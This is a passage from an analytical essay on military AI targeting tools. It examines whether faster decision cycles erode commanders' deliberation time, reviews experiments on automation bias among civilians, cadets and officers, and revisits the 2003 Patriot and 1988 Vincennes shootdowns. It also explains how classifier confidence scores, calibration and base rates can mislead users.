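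Fear of a faster opponent is one reason to shorten the cycle. Commanders set goals for speed long before Maven. Vision of Humanity reports that in 2000 John Jumper, then head of US Air Combat Command, wanted newly found targets destroyed in "single-digit minutes". Such a goal limits the total time, so commanders can deliberate only for as long as the other stages allow. Even a mistaken fear can shorten the cycle. A commander who has 38 minutes but believes the enemy needs only 20 has a reason to act within 20. If the enemy reasons the same way, both sides give up thinking time and neither gains a lead. Vision of Humanity also reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warns of adversaries who will not pause for "theatrical debates" about the technology. He may be right, but he also has a commercial interest in the warning because Palantir sells this technology.

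Allies can create the same pressure. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, imagines two allied teams that receive identical surveillance data during an exercise. One fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a human review. The strike comes late, both teams watch the same area, and aircraft waste fuel. She proposes common rules for acting on AI outputs, but a coalition in a hurry could also synchronize the teams by dropping the slower team's review.

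Output targets work more directly, because they make each careful review look like a delay to the next one. Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, quote an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender: "the targets never end. You have another 36,000 waiting." A list that long puts pressure on the officer to hurry, even without an order. One person could clear it in 200 hours at 20 seconds per target, but would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, at ten minutes per target.

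Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, are most useful on the third pressure, superiors who treat delay as failure. Their title refers to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt outpaces them, they eat the surplus or stuff it into their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and calls for more speed. An officer facing a queue of machine recommendations can similarly approve them in bundles, accept them with little scrutiny, or change the system's settings so that fewer cases need human review. Each option clears the queue, and a superior who sees only that it is empty will conclude that the officer can handle more.

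This mechanism is plausible, but Hill and Gerras support it with psychological theory and reported testimony, not measurements. They also have in mind high-intensity war, with masses of drones and sensors and a never-ending queue, whereas the captain in the strait has only one aircraft to deal with. Hill and Gerras expect human approval to fail when decisions are made at machine speed, so they think militaries will probably end up letting AI make some lethal decisions without it, a conclusion most critics of decision compression will not like.

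Ammunition shortages, not just restraint, may limit how much time these pressures absorb. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) point out that artillery units with a faster firing process will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. A headquarters with no shells left cannot turn faster analysis into more strikes, so its officers may regain some time to deliberate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose addressing the shortage with an AI tool for ammunition planning, which would remove this limit.

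### The case that commanders gain time

Slow staff work has not reliably prevented mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Both happened despite large staffs and established procedures. If people spend most of a long cycle copying data between systems, shortening the cycle removes little deliberation. Probasco found that without Maven the firing process was entirely manual, and that people could make errors when they collected data, requested permission and matched munitions.

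A shorter process also lets a commander decide later. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour routine by which American headquarters plan each day's flights. Aircraft that take off on Thursday carry out a plan that staff began on Monday. If software cut the cycle to 24 hours, the commander could begin on Wednesday with two more days of information, or spend those days considering whether to attack at all. This may be the defenders' most persuasive argument, because here faster analysis gives the commander both more time to think and newer evidence. It holds only if the commander waits, and the same software would also let a headquarters plan three times as often.

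Saved time can also go into checks that a hurried staff leaves out. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that so much relevant information sits outside orderly databases that people working by hand can hardly use it within a fast targeting cycle. Palantir's Target Workbench has optional AI that searches this material for signs of civilians near a target. The claim that it is useful comes partly from a Palantir engineer, so it needs independent testing. But such a search might have found an analyst's note about changes at the Minab site, which lay in a separate system for years.

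Defenders can add that people do much of their deliberating before a decision window opens. Georgia Tech (2026) attributes the speed of the American campaigns in Venezuela and Iran to decades of trial and error, during which the military refined how it gathers intelligence, evaluates options and assesses damage. So, they can argue, a quick approval can be the last step of a long process. This argument holds for a fixed site that lawyers have already examined, if someone checks whether the site has changed. It is weaker for an unexpected aircraft in a strait, because nobody has deliberated about it in advance.

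Hill and Gerras quote the official position, as given in 2023 by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, that AI can make commanders' decisions both faster and more accurate, and that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". But an officer is equally responsible with three seconds to decide or thirty minutes, so responsibility does not guarantee time to deliberate. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, gives the aim of the eight-hour operator course as "more informed decisions, faster", which leaves open how much of the saved time should go to the person deciding.

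The time saved may also be smaller than the example above assumes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to the tools they propose is data, much of which individual units keep in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets. If staff have to collect those files before the software can start, the total time does not fall from 30 minutes to 2. The tools they propose for resupply and air tasking do not yet exist, so their expectation that these would preserve "quality and human judgement" is a forecast.

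### Time pressure and reliance on AI

If a command does use the saved time to decide sooner, its officers will have to judge AI advice under time pressure. Several experiments, mostly with civilians, have tested how people do this. The most useful is *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), in which participants recruited online played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. For each alien, they saw a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules, from which a careful reader could always work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an adequate but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, each with a short explanation.

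In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw a 60-second countdown for each alien and another countdown for the whole session. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red, but nothing else happened. Some people received no advice, some saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Another group received a random mixture. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of flawed recommendations that people followed.

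| Advice | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Accuracy, without and with timer | Overreliance, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86, 44 | 0.66, 0.51 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 76, 41 | 0.77, 0.74 | 41%, 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79, 55 | 0.79, 0.76 | 36%, 44% |

Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the timer cut the time per decision by almost half and raised the share of flawed recommendations they followed by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. About 40 of every 100 recommendations were flawed, so people followed roughly seven more flawed ones per 100 puzzles. This supports the critics' fear that people check the machine's advice less under time pressure.

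The same table also supports the defenders. The timer reduced accuracy most among people without advice, from 0.66 to 0.51, while accuracy with advice barely changed. If time will be short anyway, decent advice is much better than none. Without a timer, people with advice took 76 seconds and people without it took 86, a difference well within the margin of error. Those with advice did not use the AI mainly to rush, even though they were told to treat as many patients as possible. Their accuracy fell only slightly under the timer because the AI was usually right, and the extra reliance on a worse AI would have reduced it more.

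An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues found a smaller effect. Its 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in alternate blocks. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle rose only from 51% to 56% with the timer on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason for the small difference is that people who had worked against the timer kept their quick habits after it disappeared. If that carries over to soldiers, a headquarters that always trains on a 25-minute cycle may not use 38 minutes when it has them. Online puzzles are very different from the work of a headquarters, but exercises could cheaply test whether the habit carries over.

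Experts show a smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown. Reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The rise was statistically significant but modest, and the scale does not distinguish between moves towards good and bad advice.

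Bad advice led the pathologists to abandon a correct first judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) in each condition. In those cases, the average error was larger under time pressure (28 percentage points against 19), but this is weak evidence because each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an almost identical rise in reliance, from 0.49 to 0.55, apparently from the same 560 assessments, so the two papers should count as one experiment.

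Other findings are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which dependence fell. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the advice less. By contrast, Rastogi and others found that more time helped people depart from an AI's suggestion and use their own knowledge.

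These results may arise because people under pressure tend to keep their first answer, whether it came from the machine or from their own judgment. This is a guess, and the eight-point rise among Swaroop's participants who answered first does not fit it well. If it is right, time pressure is more dangerous when a screen opens with the machine's label and a ranked list, as the captain's does.

How long people choose to spend on a task also seems to matter. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one opinion. Those who spent little time on the task were more influenced by the assistant's opinion. However, the writers chose their own pace, so some may have finished early because they already agreed with the assistant or cared little about the subject.

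None of these experiments gave participants an enemy, a chain of command or responsibility for lives. Participants also had much less time than the minutes or hours available in a headquarters, where people can ask a colleague. The experiments are fairly good evidence that a tight deadline can increase reliance on advice that appears first, but poor evidence of how large that effect would be among commanders. They also can't show which of the two predictions is right, because the researchers imposed the deadline, and the open question is whether a command would impose one.

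### Timing commanders

None of the studies discussed here timed how long commanders deliberate with and without AI. The DASH experiments instead timed how quickly people and software produced plans, and Probasco reported staff numbers and output. Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, come closest to a general answer. They coded 388 academic, military and institutional sources and concluded that AI shifts people from deliberating directly to validating machine-generated options. But they classified claims about decision speed in these sources rather than timing decisions. If many of the sources repeat the same assumption, the size of the sample adds little evidence for it.

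A direct test would put comparable staffs through the same crisis exercise, some with the software and some without. Observers would record when the first report arrived, when the commander had a usable recommendation and when the commander decided. They would also need to distinguish time spent questioning an analyst from time spent waiting for a call. Most importantly, each headquarters would have to set its own pace. Fixing the decision window in advance would rule out a faster decision cycle, which is one of the main ways the critics expect deliberation time to be lost.

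## How often do military users follow wrong machine advice?

In an experiment on telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed an AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for similar civilians. These are the most direct figures for automation bias among future officers, but they come from an online survey, not a crisis. Two real shootdowns suggest that a crew's training and standing orders matter at least as much as individual judgement.

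### Commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. The captain in the strait would make one by firing on a lost civilian pilot because the screen showed the plane as "hostile". An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The captain would make one if the software never marked an attacking aircraft and nobody checked the raw radar picture.

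*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Tesla's driver-assistance software to illustrate omission. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, did not brake. The Minab strike may be a military example, if staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance.

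Errors of commission are easier to measure than errors of omission, because an experimenter can give people a wrong answer and count how many accept it. Both aircraft experiments did this, so their results don't cover errors of omission.

### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features, such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear pictures, with immediate feedback and no time limit.

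Participants then completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each identification. The aircraft's features were partly hidden in the five easier rounds, and at least one feature was completely hidden in the five harder rounds. After each first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. In the control condition, they received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

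The researchers varied three things about the recommendation at random:

- its source, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- the source's preparation, either "extensive testing and training" or testing that was still under way;
- its accuracy, with right and wrong recommendations equally likely.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected willingness to follow the AI to rise and then fall as a person's background in AI increased. They measured that background with questions on knowledge, familiarity and experience. They based their prediction on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Someone who knows nothing about AI may be wary of it, someone who knows a little may trust it too much, and an expert should know when to check it.

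The results followed this curve. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The people most inclined to follow the AI were fairly ordinary members of the public, with close to the average level of background. The upper end of the curve is less certain because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

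The curve shows only how often people changed their minds, although it is often described as a measure of automation bias. The 25% includes people who used the AI well by switching from a wrong answer to a right one. A separate analysis in the same study looked at the direction of the changes. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that went from wrong to right, instead of the reverse, rose from about 50% to almost 70% as AI background increased. Those with the least background were no better than chance at telling good advice from bad. This is decent evidence that AI background helps weak performers judge advice, but it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would have the same effect.

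The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing between two possible answers. Many participants therefore had little skill of their own to weigh against the advice, and deferring to an adviser with "extensive testing" is not obviously a bias in someone who is guessing.

### The West Point experiment

Horowitz and Kahn repeated the task in May 2025 with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point and report the results in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

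Their main test uses only the easier rounds, in which a participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an AI | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
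| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Reported "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% is about half the 8.3% because its denominator also includes rounds in which the AI was right. The 8.3% better measures how often cadets follow wrong advice. It comes from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. It rests on few mistakes, since the cadets followed wrong AI advice only 20 times in total in the easier rounds.

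Even 8.3% understates the risk for someone whose first answer is right, because it includes cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not be led astray. If first answers were right as often as they were during practice, cadets abandoned about 10% of their right answers after wrong advice, and civilians abandoned about 35%. These figures are rough, because time pressure and hidden features probably made first answers worse than they were during practice.

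Cadets treated the AI and the human analyst almost identically, switching after 6.5% of the AI's recommendations and 6.1% of the human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A human adviser who was wrong as often as the AI would probably have misled them about as much. This matters when the alternative to software is a staff officer rather than no advice.

The description of the adviser made more difference. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Both advisers were wrong half the time, but the cadets got no feedback that would have shown them this, so they were responding to a claim about quality. An exaggerated claim from a supplier or a superior might influence them just as much. The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, which it would be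 in most settings, because a well-tested system should be right more often. The description applied to the adviser as a whole, unlike the captain's 78%, which applies to a single aircraft.

The exact switching rates also need some caution, because the same paper's summary table lists an overall rate of 14% for cadets, about twice the average of 8.5% and 4.6%, and shows a similar gap for civilians. The contrast between the two descriptions is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

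### The 44% who rejected good advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that cadets and civilians were about equally prone to algorithm aversion, at 44% and 45%, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the totals suggest that the aversion figure also includes cases of simple agreement. If the finding held, it would be important, because it would mean that people more often reject good machine advice than follow bad advice.

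The paper describes the test as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each round had only two possible answers and the AI was right at random half the time, so it should have contradicted participants in about half the rounds, however skilled they were. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and an AI advised them in about four-ninths of these, or about 524 rounds. About 262 of those should have been contradictions, but the reported total is 516, which is close to the number of all easier rounds with an AI. The civilian total of 1,592 is also close to the 1,560 expected for all such rounds.

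So the count of "aversion" seems to include people who had already agreed with correct advice. A cadet who rightly called an aircraft friendly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the 229 cases of "aversion" would make up 89% of those 258. It is implausible that cadets rejected correct advice that often, but unsurprising that they kept their first answer that often, because they were usually right to begin with.

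Practice scores allow a rough correction. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, about 199 of the 229 cases involved no disagreement. In the other 30, cadets would have rejected correct advice, which is about half of the 59 rounds in which they needed it. The same calculation suggests that civilians rejected about four-fifths of the corrections they needed. On these assumptions, cadets were better than civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that aversion did not differ. But the assumptions are shaky, so it is safer to conclude that the rate of aversion is unknown.

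This problem does not affect the count of times participants followed wrong advice, because only a participant who had first answered correctly could switch to a wrong answer.

### Training is one explanation among several

The experiment did not test whether training caused the gap between cadets and civilians, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents it as an effect of training. Every cadet had West Point's training and no civilian did, so the gap could come from any other difference between the groups. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

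The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The civilians took part in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI a common tool, and the cadets in 2025. The researchers reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI is still shallow. Their own model gives this reply some support, because AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. But the same result weakens the explanation that cadets resisted bad advice because West Point had taught them about AI, since those who knew more should then have resisted it better.

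Cadets were more doubtful than civilians that AI is more accurate than people, but trust in AI did not measurably predict who followed its wrong advice either.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. Civilians scored 52% on the practice pictures, barely better than guessing, while cadets scored 77%, which shows that most of them could identify the aircraft. People who can see the answer have less need for advice, and cadets switched less than civilians after both human and AI advice. The gap remains large after adjusting for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but a score from five pictures is a crude measure of skill. Effort could also matter, since a future officer has more reason than a survey respondent to care about telling friend from enemy.

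Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he thinks the result shows that training could work. A direct test would be to give some cadets a course on AI advice and others a different course, then give all of them the aircraft task.

### From aircraft pictures to an operations room

The experiment probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in practice, partly because participants always answered before they saw the AI's recommendation. Targeting software has usually marked the object before a person looks at it. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, people solving timed puzzles followed flawed advice more often when they saw it at the start (59%) than when they saw it after giving a first answer (44%).

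The AI in the experiment was also wrong half the time, which would be a very poor record for a military system. Better systems can make users less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 200 correct identifications has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

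The number of mistakes that get through depends on how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers follow its wrong advice. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time, as the cadets did, would let about four through. Reviewers who followed it 59% of the time, as the timed puzzle-solvers did, would let about 30 through. Neither figure is a forecast for Maven, but the gap shows why the cadets' low rate can't be assumed to hold in a headquarters.

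The risk of escalation also depends on which mistake people make. Wrongly accepting "enemy" could lead to an attack on a friendly or neutral aircraft, while wrongly accepting "friendly" could leave a ship exposed. The published results combine the two errors. Participants had no colleague to consult and had to choose one label or the other, whereas the captain in the strait can turn away and keep watching. Every round had a time limit, so the study does not show how much haste contributed to the errors.

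### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

The opposite problem appeared in an experiment at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 trainee officers operated a simulated remote weapon in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which an unknown person approached or walked past friendly troops. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

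Some clips had labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with the orders and the laws of war. Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions, and incorrect ones did not significantly worsen them. What the person in the clip was carrying affected decisions much more.

In the first series of clips, the person held either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used an ordinary logit model, the usual choice for such data, their figures for the sharper video imply that about 93% of decisions were correct for the rifle and 29% for the camera. Trainees would then have shot most of the people carrying cameras. Software that correctly recognised the camera could have prevented many of these errors, but the labels made no detectable difference. In the second series, about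 95% of decisions were correct anyway, so even excellent labels could not have helped much.

This result fits neither side's expectations in the dispute over decision compression. Critics expect people to repeat the machine's mistakes, while defenders expect the machine to help people avoid their own. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their eyes more than the labels, partly because the briefing had warned them that the labels might be wrong. Because of that warning, the experiment is a poor guide to how a unit would behave if its commander had praised the software. The sample was also so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The labels only named what was on the screen and did not recommend shooting, so the trainees had less to defer to than the captain does.

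### What senior officers say about trust

Cadets and trainees have little command experience. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, the officers read descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army uses in a large war against an equally capable enemy. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

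Civilian deaths affected trust most. It was 0.31 lower when the technology led to the most civilian deaths than when it led to the fewest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with partial human control. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

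Lushenko argues that these answers contradict the idea that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The answers are good evidence that senior officers trust AI only under certain conditions, but weak evidence about whether they defer to it. An officer can sincerely distrust AI in a survey and still accept its recommendation at three in the morning, and in the aircraft experiments stated trust did not predict who followed wrong advice. The feature with the largest effect was also an outcome, the number of civilian deaths, which an officer doesn't yet know when deciding whether to approve a strike.

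The link to crisis decisions is weaker than the title suggests. The scenario described a technology in a war that had already begun, and the officers did not have to advise a leader on whether to go to war. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and suggests that other researchers ask explicitly about strategic decisions.

### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

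In two air-defence disasters, crews made opposite mistakes with similar machines. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both can fire automatically, as White describes for AEGIS, or be set so that a person makes the identifications. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show that an organisation can build automation bias, or its opposite, into its procedures.

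During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. Army guidance from the previous year had made automatic engagement the default, partly because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. According to Kahn and colleagues, critics also blamed training that favoured rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews further reason to trust it. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and technical failures.

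Some of the friendly-fire incidents that year happened in semi-automatic mode, in which the system proposes an engagement and a person has to confirm it. Someone therefore approved the wrong target, which is an error of commission. It would be unfair to blame only the individual operator, because the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. Experiments with lone participants can't capture the pressure of such training, as *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges when it warns that procedures can also lead people to trust AI too much.

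The Navy gave people a larger role in AEGIS, with several sailors helping to identify each track even when the system could do so automatically. The cruiser USS Vincennes still shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

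*What is Human in Judgment?* presents the shootdown as algorithm aversion and states that the crew "rejected" a correct identification. It relies on the earlier brief by Kahn and colleagues, who write only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, and a crew that misreads a display has not decided to distrust it. "Correct identification" may also be too strong. According to the brief, when AEGIS is in manual mode, the operator assigns the identity after weighing the aircraft's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio query, so the machine may have supplied correct data without concluding that the aircraft was an airliner.

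The Vincennes is the closest real counterpart to the captain in the strait, and it suggests that better advice may not be enough in such cases. The crew expected an attack and misreported even whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so a more accurate label on the same screen might not have changed their minds. Standing instructions can also lead a crew to treat an aircraft as hostile. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that the radio query equipment might be faulty, but it also told crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. Under that rule, the captain would have to treat the silent aircraft as hostile whether the screen showed 78% or 20%.

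## Do confidence scores hasten decisions?

A captain not bound by a standing rule may treat a 78% confidence score as a reason to fire or as a reason to wait. Experiments give little support to the fear that numbers make people hasty in general. When 407 security officials read about risky operations, those who saw probabilities as numbers were no keener to act than those who saw them as words, and were clearly less keen in one scenario. But high scores seem to speed people up and low scores seem to slow them down, so the main danger is a high score that is wrong.

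### Where the 78% comes from

Software that labels aircraft is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. A typical neural-network classifier takes in measurements such as speed, height and radar reflection and computes a raw score for each category. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With only two categories, hostile and civilian, the formula is:

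confidence in "hostile" = e^h ÷ (e^h + e^c)

Here h and c are the raw scores for hostile and civilian, and e is about 2.718. The result depends only on the gap between h and c. A gap of 1.27 gives 0.78, or 78%. This is the textbook method, but Maven or Aegis may work differently.

The formula does not ensure that 78 of every 100 tracks scored at 78% are hostile. Doubling both raw scores would turn the 78% into 93%, although the program would still give every track the same label. Two programs can therefore be right equally often and show very different scores. Training tends to push the scores up. Developers adjust the network until the right label for each practice example scores as close to 1 as possible, and once the network labels nearly all the examples correctly, it can improve further only by widening the gaps between raw scores. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Guo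 and others for the finding that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, so that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong.

To check a system's calibration, analysts need many past cases with known answers. They group the cases by score and plot a calibration curve, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share that turned out true on the vertical axis. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the curve is a diagonal line.

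The expected calibration error is a common summary of the curve. For each group of cases, analysts take the gap between the score and the share that proved true, weight it by the group's share of all cases, and add up the results. Suppose a system scores 60 tracks at 0.9 and 40 tracks at 0.6, and 48 of the first group and 24 of the second are hostile. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

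A small average calibration error can hide large errors in the cases that matter most. If a test covers 10,000 routine tracks and 50 silent aircraft near a warship, scores that are off by 50 percentage points for all 50 aircraft add at most about 0.25 percentage points to the average error. A supplier could truthfully report excellent calibration for a system that fails in the captain's situation.

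A program can also be well calibrated without any skill. If half of all tracks are hostile, a program that shows 50% for every track is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score penalizes this fault too. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better, and the program that always shows 50% gets 0.25.

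### A 90% score that means 8%

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead once the system moves to a place where hostile aircraft are rarer. Suppose engineers calibrated a system on tracks of which half were hostile, and a score of 0.90 was right 90% of the time. The odds that such a track was hostile were then 9 to 1. Now a navy uses the system in a strait where only 1 track in 100 is hostile. If nothing else changes, the new odds are:

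9 × 1/99 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of about 8%. Counting aircraft gives the same result. In the original data, 450 of 1,000 hostile tracks and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones might have scored 0.90. Among 10,000 tracks in the strait, 100 are hostile and 9,900 are harmless. At the same rates, 45 hostile tracks and 495 harmless ones score 0.90, so about 8% of the tracks with that score (45 of 540) are hostile.

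| Share of tracks that are hostile | True chance behind a 90% score | True chance behind a 78% score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 78% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |

White's advice to demand near-certainty from the machine when a crisis is unclear looks sensible, because in the strait the score would have to reach 99.9% before the true chance was 90%.

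Scores can also understate the threat. If engineers calibrate a system in quiet waters, where 1 track in 100 is hostile, and war then makes half of them hostile, a track scored at 10% has about a 92% chance of being hostile, and a captain who relied on the score could lose the ship.

The condition "if nothing else changes" requires that hostile and harmless aircraft each look to the sensors as they did in the original data. In a crisis, however, an attacker may imitate an airliner, and airliners may leave their usual routes. Nobody knows the share of hostile tracks in advance either, so the captain has to guess how many silent aircraft in a tense week are attackers. The estimated chance of attack may depend more on that guess than on the radar. An 8% chance may still justify a warning or a turn away, but it is a poor basis for shooting.

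People often ignore base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer. So only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians often give a far higher figure.

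Their own experiment tested whether AI advice makes this worse. Forty-six online participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using one AI trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed AI made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on its advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The participants were few and had no medical training. But a military system trained on wartime data would have the same flaw during a tense peace, because its data would overrepresent enemies.

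### A language model's stated confidence

A language model, such as the one that ran inside Maven, generates text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on how probable it is given the text so far. If an officer asks how sure it is, the model can write "90%" the same way it writes any other words. Developers can train a model to write better-calibrated numbers, but the number does not come from comparing fixed categories, as a classifier's score does. The model's internal probabilities are no direct substitute, because they apply to wording. A model may split its probability between "hostile" and "enemy" even though both answers mean the same thing.

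A language model's prose can also convey confidence without a number. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and others showed 301 people explanations from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews evidence that hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, also without improving accuracy.

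In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to answer when shown the most persuasive explanations of an AI's predictions, even though timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen. Explanations also made people rely on the predictions more, and much of that increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. An officer could therefore take longer to decide and still follow bad advice.

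### Probability and analytic confidence

Intelligence agencies use "confidence" to mean analytic confidence, not probability. American guidelines tie it to factors such as the quality of sources, gaps in knowledge and the potential for deception. An intelligence officer who sees "high confidence" on a targeting screen could think the evidence is strong, when the software has computed only a high probability.

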